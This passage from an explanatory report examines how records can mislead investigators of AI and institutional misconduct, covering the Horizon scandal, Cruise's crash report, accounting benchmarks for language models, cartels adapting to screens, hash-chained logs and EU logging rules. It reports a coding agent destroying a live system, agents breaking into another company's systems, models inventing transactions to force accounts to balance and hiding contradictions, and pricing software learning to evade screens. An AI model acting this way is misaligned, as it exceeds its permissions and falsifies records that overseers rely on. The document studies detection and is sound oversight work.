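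Public filings such as budgets also appear too slowly to catch sudden failures. Bollinger and colleagues describe one from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business tried to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Filings are better suited to detecting gradual change. Bollinger and colleagues think that when an agent proves useful, staff are likely to check its work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

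Nobody has tested the method on a confirmed case. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their framework against real incidents of AI systems operating outside human control because none had been confirmed. The OpenAI agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems would not be a suitable test for this trace, since purchasing records and budgets don't normally show a break-in. Without confirmed cases, nobody can measure the power of a screen on public filings. Its false-positive rate is easier to estimate, because an investigator could run the screen on filings from years before the institutions used AI agents and count the flags.

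## When those being watched can shape the records

A false-positive rate measured on old filings may not hold once institutions know about the screen, because they can change what they record or what they do. Their records can then mislead in four ways, which the insurer's claim log illustrates.

| How the record misleads | Example |
|---|---|
| False entry | The log shows ten minutes of review for a file that the doctor never opened |
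| Omission | The log leaves out some refusals, or the reasons for them |
| Control over which cases are recorded | Clerks turn doubtful claims away before anyone logs them |
| Behaviour changed to pass a known test | The insurer changes when it issues refusals because it knows that the regulator looks for bursts |

A colluding seller can pass an audit by overstating its costs, and a San Diego patient says an AI scribe added false statements of consent to his notes. Faulty software can also write false entries without anyone lying.

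Checking entries one by one won't reveal that the operator chose which cases to record. Suppose 1,000 people ask a lender about a loan, staff talk 200 of them out of applying, and the lender refuses 80 of the other 800. The log shows a refusal rate of 10 per cent, and all 800 entries are accurate. But the lender turned away 280 of the 1,000 people, or 28 per cent.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

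Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but its use by the British Post Office is a well-known case of institutions trusting false records over the people accused because of them. The Post Office began installing the system, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, generally had to pay the difference if they held less cash than Horizon calculated.

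Some of those differences came from software errors. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was transferring £8,000 to an outreach branch when the screen appeared to freeze. She pressed the key several times, and Horizon recorded the receipt four times. The accounts then showed a false shortfall of £24,000.

The Post Office treated many shortfalls as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions.

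A shortfall in the accounts can result from theft or a software error, but the two should leave different traces elsewhere. Cash has to be at a branch before anyone can steal it, and nobody had sent the outreach branch £32,000. An investigator who compared the amount sent with the amount recorded as received would have found the error without seeing Horizon's code.

### Cruise's report of a crash

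On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which Cruise employees already knew about.

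An analyst counting crashes per million miles would still have counted this one correctly, but the omission removed the part of the event that mattered most for determining responsibility. A human driver had started the collision, and the software alone then caused the vehicle to move off again.

California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

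### Language models as bookkeepers

AI systems can also write the records that investigators rely on. In 2025 the research company Penrose tested whether language models could keep a real software company's accounts. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of the company's financial data and compared the models' accuracy with a human accountant's, according to ifa, an Australian publication for financial advisers. When the accounts did not balance, some models entered transactions unsupported by the evidence until the accounts balanced.

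Accountants compare the books with bank statements because a mismatch reveals mistakes. If a model invents a transaction to remove the mismatch, the original mistake remains, but an auditor who later compares only the totals will find that they agree.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with invented companies. Models were given sets of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked to write journal entries that cited the supporting documents, then a balance sheet. Some sets contained a deliberate contradiction, such as two documents that gave different closing balances. For those sets, the correct response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

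In one experiment, a program recalculated each model's balance sheet from the model's own entries, reported any differences to the model, and let it revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. But the share of contradictions the models correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Tumpati and colleagues explain that the feedback pushed the models to reconcile documents they should have reported as contradictory.

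The experiment included only 23 sets with contradictions, so those falls correspond to 3, 4 and 12 sets, and the smallest is not statistically significant. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is large enough to take seriously. A check that rewards agreement can lead to less honest record-keeping, because it is easier to force the numbers to agree than to find out why they disagree.

Entries can also cite the wrong evidence even when their numbers are correct. When Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct accounts and amount, it still cited the wrong documents 52 per cent of the time. Stronger instructions about citations lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. The model mostly had trouble telling the documents apart, and was not simply ignoring instructions.

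Balancing is therefore weak evidence that an entry is correct, because a payment recorded in the wrong account still balances. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested models on transactions in crypto-assets. In the models' best of three attempts, 97.8 per cent of amounts were right, but the best model completed only 57 per cent of tasks correctly in at least one of its three attempts. The remaining errors were mainly wrong accounts and missing lines.

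*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 160 tasks written by accountants. Claude Fable 5 came first but met only 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria. In one task, it treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The benchmark favours tasks that earlier models did poorly on, so the score probably understates how well models handle routine bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues conclude that models need training to refuse entries that the evidence does not support.

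### How a test for price jumps can help a cartel

Companies can also pass a screen by changing their conduct while keeping accurate records. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models firms that bid repeatedly for public contracts while a competition authority examines their bids. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid. One example shows how a test meant to catch cartels can make a cartel possible.

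Suppose two firms compete for a series of contracts. The buyer will pay at most $100,000 for each, and for simplicity, the work costs the firms nothing. If both always bid $100,000, chance decides the winner and each earns an average of $50,000 per contract. Either firm could bid slightly less and take almost $100,000, but the other would retaliate by bidding zero from then on.

That threat works only if the firms value future income enough. If a dollar from the next contract is worth 40 cents to them today, an endless series of $50,000 payments is worth 50,000/(1 − 0.4), or about $83,000. Undercutting brings in almost $100,000, so the cartel collapses. With ten firms, each would get a smaller share, and the cartel would collapse if they valued the next dollar at less than 90 cents.

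Now suppose the authority announces that on a certain date it will look for a large, lasting jump or drop in the winning bid and penalise both firms if it finds one. This is a common test, because prices may change suddenly when a cartel forms or collapses. If one firm undercuts the other, retaliation will drive the winning bid from almost $100,000 to zero, and both firms will fail the test. If the present value of the penalty is more than $50,000, undercutting is no longer profitable. The firms then keep bidding $100,000 and pass the test because the price stays steady.

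The firms must adjust their bids slightly on the last contract before the test, because a firm that undercut the others then would face no retaliation before the authority looked at the data. They therefore lower their bids by the largest amount that the test allows, so any further cut would count as a jump. The authority's penalty then deters undercutting, which the firms' own threat of retaliation was too weak to prevent. The economists Cyrenne and Harrington had found the same danger in earlier models in which authorities investigate large, rapid price changes.

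### Why safe tests avoid this

Ortner and colleagues call a firm competitive if it makes the most profitable bid in each auction, given how the others are bidding, without regard to later rewards or retaliation. A test is safe if such a firm passes with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grows. This must hold in every situation the authority considers plausible, whatever the firm's costs or knowledge of its rivals, and even if those rivals are colluding.

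The test for price jumps isn't safe, because a firm that leaves a cartel and starts competing can fail it along with its former partners. With a safe test, the firm can expect to pass after it leaves, so the other members can't use the penalty to keep it in the cartel.

This protection has limits when data are scarce. A competitive firm still has a small chance of failing the test, and a very large penalty could make that chance a real threat. The protection also covers only firms that compete throughout the period the authority examines, so a firm that leaves the cartel halfway through is not guaranteed to pass.

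An authority can combine a safe test with any other screen if it flags only the firms that fail both. The combination is still safe, because a competitive firm will almost surely pass the safe test. The authority could therefore start with a familiar screen that is easy to run, then run the safe test only on firms that fail that screen.

Safe tests can also make collusion less profitable. One such test flags firms that lose too many auctions by a tiny margin. Suppose preparing a bid costs at least 2 per cent of the maximum price, and a firm loses more than 5 per cent of its auctions by less than 0.1 per cent of that price. Firms bid only if they expect to recover the cost of preparing the bid, so each extra contract must be worth at least 2 per cent of the maximum price to the firm. If it cut all its bids by 0.1 per cent of the maximum price, it would lose at most that amount per auction.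 It would gain more than that on average from the extra contracts, since 5 per cent of 2 per cent is 0.1 per cent, so a competitive firm would already have made the cut.

Two colluding firms that both bid the maximum price tie every time, so they would fail the test. To pass, they have to keep their bids apart and accept less than the maximum for some contracts. In the model, this can lower their profits enough that undercutting each other becomes attractive again and the cartel collapses.

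Cartels that survive will adjust until they almost always pass the tests. Passing is so weak as evidence of honesty that a regulator who sees few flags can't tell whether she has prevented collusion or only changed its form. Testing one firm at a time may also miss coordination that can't be seen in any one bidder's record.

### Missing bids in Japan

Ortner and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in about 400 auctions that the Japanese city of Tsuchiura held between May 2007 and October 2009. The median auction had five bidders, and the median winning bid was about $98,000. Very few losing bids were close to the winning bid, and very few winning bids were close to the maximum price.

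The missing losing bids are suspicious because they mean winners could have charged more. If a firm raised all its bids by 1 per cent and still won just as many contracts, it would earn more from each one. A competitive firm would keep raising its bids until a further rise of 1 per cent lost it at least 1 per cent of its contracts. Another safe test checks for this, and the Tsuchiura bids fail it. The test resembles the audit of calibrated regret but covers only one alternative, a slightly higher bid.

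Competition authorities often use screens that flag auctions in which the bids are unusually close together. To avoid being flagged, a cartel could tell its members to keep their bids apart, which would leave the gap seen in Tsuchiura. Ortner and colleagues therefore think the missing bids may be a response to such screens, and call the evidence suggestive.

The evidence that firms colluded is stronger than the evidence that they were responding to a screen. *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same four economists, reports the same gap in about 90,000 auctions held by a Japanese ministry between 2001 and 2006. The gap almost disappeared among bids below 80 per cent of the maximum price, where collusion is less likely. Bidders' preference for round numbers can't easily explain this, because it should affect low bids too.

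Chassang and colleagues also examined four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority had investigated for collusion. In three of the groups, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group, suppliers of prestressed concrete, at first denied the accusations and kept colluding for some time, according to court documents.

These results connect the gap with collusion but don't show why the cartels left it. A cartel might keep its losing bids well above the winning one to make sure that the chosen firm wins. Ortner and colleagues mention another explanation, that the gap arises when a mediator helps a cartel coordinate its bids. They list Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not Japan, as countries whose authorities use statistical screens. Researchers could test for adaptation more directly if they knew when bidders had learned of a screen,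 because the gap should appear or widen after that date.

Clearer evidence of adaptation comes from company mergers. Ortner and colleagues cite two studies in which unusually many deals fell just below the size that triggers closer regulatory scrutiny.

AI systems might adapt to a screen even if nobody tells them to. If a firm trained its pricing software to maximise profit after penalties, the software could learn to avoid whatever pattern triggered them, just as simulated sellers learned to avoid price wars. The firm might not know this was happening, and its records would all be accurate.

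### Records kept by the other side

A false entry is harder to sustain if a counterparty with the opposite interest has its own record of the event. An investigator can compare an insurer's log with the refusal notices held by clinics to find refusals that the insurer altered or left out.

The comparison fails if both parties gain from the same falsehood, as a clinic and its patient might from an exaggerated diagnosis. It also can't reveal a claim that the clinic never submitted because the insurer's staff discouraged it. When a company has changed its conduct to pass a screen, both sides' records will be accurate and agree.

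The person with the opposing interest often has no usable record. The pedestrian in San Francisco had good reason to want a full account of the crash, but the footage came from Cruise's own cameras. Subpostmasters could count the cash in their branches, but their word carried less weight than Horizon's figures. A second record helps only if the investigator can obtain it and is willing to believe it over the first.

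### Hash-chained logs

Tamper-evident logs are designed to reveal later changes to a record. They use hashes, the short codes that also tie an AI agent's mandates to a shopping cart. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. In a hash-chained log, each entry's code depends on both the entry and the previous code.

In a simplified version with three insurance claims, each claim's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the claim amount and dividing by 97. The starting code is 0.

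| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Code | Code if entry 2 becomes $750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 7 × 0 + 400 = 400 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | $250 | 7 × 12 + 250 = 334 | 43 | 58 |
| 3 | $900 | 7 × 43 + 900 = 1,201 | 37 | 45 |

If someone later changes the second claim from $250 to $750, the final code changes from 37 to 45. If they delete the claim instead, the final code becomes 14. Anyone who kept the original final code can recalculate the chain and see that the log has changed. This simple formula has only 97 possible codes, so different amounts often produce the same one. SHA-256, a function widely used in practice, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes.

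Someone outside the company has to keep a copy of the latest code. Otherwise, an insurer that controlled the whole log could change an entry, recalculate all the later codes and present a chain that looks intact. If the insurer sent the latest code to a regulator every evening, the regulator could detect any later change to the entries up to that point. The insurer could still alter each day's entries before sending that evening's code.

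A matching code proves that nobody has altered the entries since the regulator received the code, but not that the entries were true. If Horizon had used a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the £32,000 receipt in Dalmellington. A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as the conversations in which the lender's staff discouraged applicants.

A hash chain is most useful when people learn only later which entries matter. An insurer using one would have to falsify the right entries in March, before it knew which refusals would lead to a lawsuit in November.

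### Random checks against reality

An investigator can find false entries by checking a random sample against the events they describe. If 1 per cent of entries are false, the probability that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only one entry in 1,000 is false, the probability falls to about 26 per cent. These probabilities are nearly the same for a log of a million entries as for one of 50,000.

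To find omissions, the investigator has to start with events and look for the matching entries. She could choose patients at random from clinics' files and check whether the insurer logged their claims. Serious crashes are rare enough that she could take every one from police and hospital records and check whether it was reported. The Cruise crash was in the record, so she would also have needed to compare the written report with the car's video to find what the report left out.

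To find people who never entered the record, an investigator could survey the public about their loan inquiries, or send test customers to the lender and compare the log with what happened to them. Both methods take more work than checking entries, but neither relies on the lender to supply the cases.

Random checks also help when a company has changed its behaviour to pass a screen. If an insurer spreads its refusals out over the day, the regulator will no longer find any bursts, but doctors who re-read a random sample of claims will still find the same share of wrongful refusals. The regulator should choose the sample only after the insurer has decided the claims, so that the insurer can't treat the selected patients better than the rest.

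An auditor can check a language model's bookkeeping in the same way, by opening the documents behind a random sample of its entries. This would reveal invented transactions and wrong citations that a comparison of totals would miss. The auditor might still miss an error like Claude Fable 5's release of the donor's money unless they also checked whether the document permitted the release.

### Penalties for omission

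A company that can gain by leaving something out needs a reason to report it. Suppose an honest report would cost the company $5 million in lost business, and an omission has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. If discovery would bring the same $5 million loss plus a fine, the fine has to exceed $45 million before honesty is cheaper on average. If better checks raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the fine would only have to exceed $5 million.

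Cruise's two financial penalties for its reports to federal authorities totaled $2 million, far less than it was spending on its driverless cars. The suspension of its permits probably hurt the company much more. Regulators may therefore deter omissions more effectively by threatening a company's permission to operate than by raising fines.

Heavy penalties also encourage companies to report everything, including minor incidents like most of those in the federal driverless-car records. Extra reports are less harmful than missing ones, but investigators have to spend time sorting them. A rule that states exactly what a report must contain would reduce this problem and make it harder for a company to excuse a deliberate omission as a misunderstanding.

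The penalty for failing to report an event should be larger than the penalty for the event itself, because a regulator who punishes companies according to how many complaints they report gives them a reason to report fewer. But a penalty for omission has no effect on a company that changes its conduct to pass a screen and then reports everything accurately.

### The EU's logging duties

The European Union will require many operators of AI systems to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems, those the law considers a serious potential danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring after the system goes on sale.

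The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit checks, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The original date for the listed areas was 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

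Many existing systems will be exempt from the logging duty at first. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules won't cover a system in use before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The listed high-risk areas include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but Legal 500 does not mention decisions on claims. A private insurer might therefore have to log how its software sets premiums but not how it refuses claims.

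Article 12 doesn't specify which events the logs of most high-risk systems must contain. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against later changes, although technical standards could add such a requirement.

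The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for an investigation that begins with a complaint, since the Cigna patient's dispute over his vitamin D test took seven months by itself.
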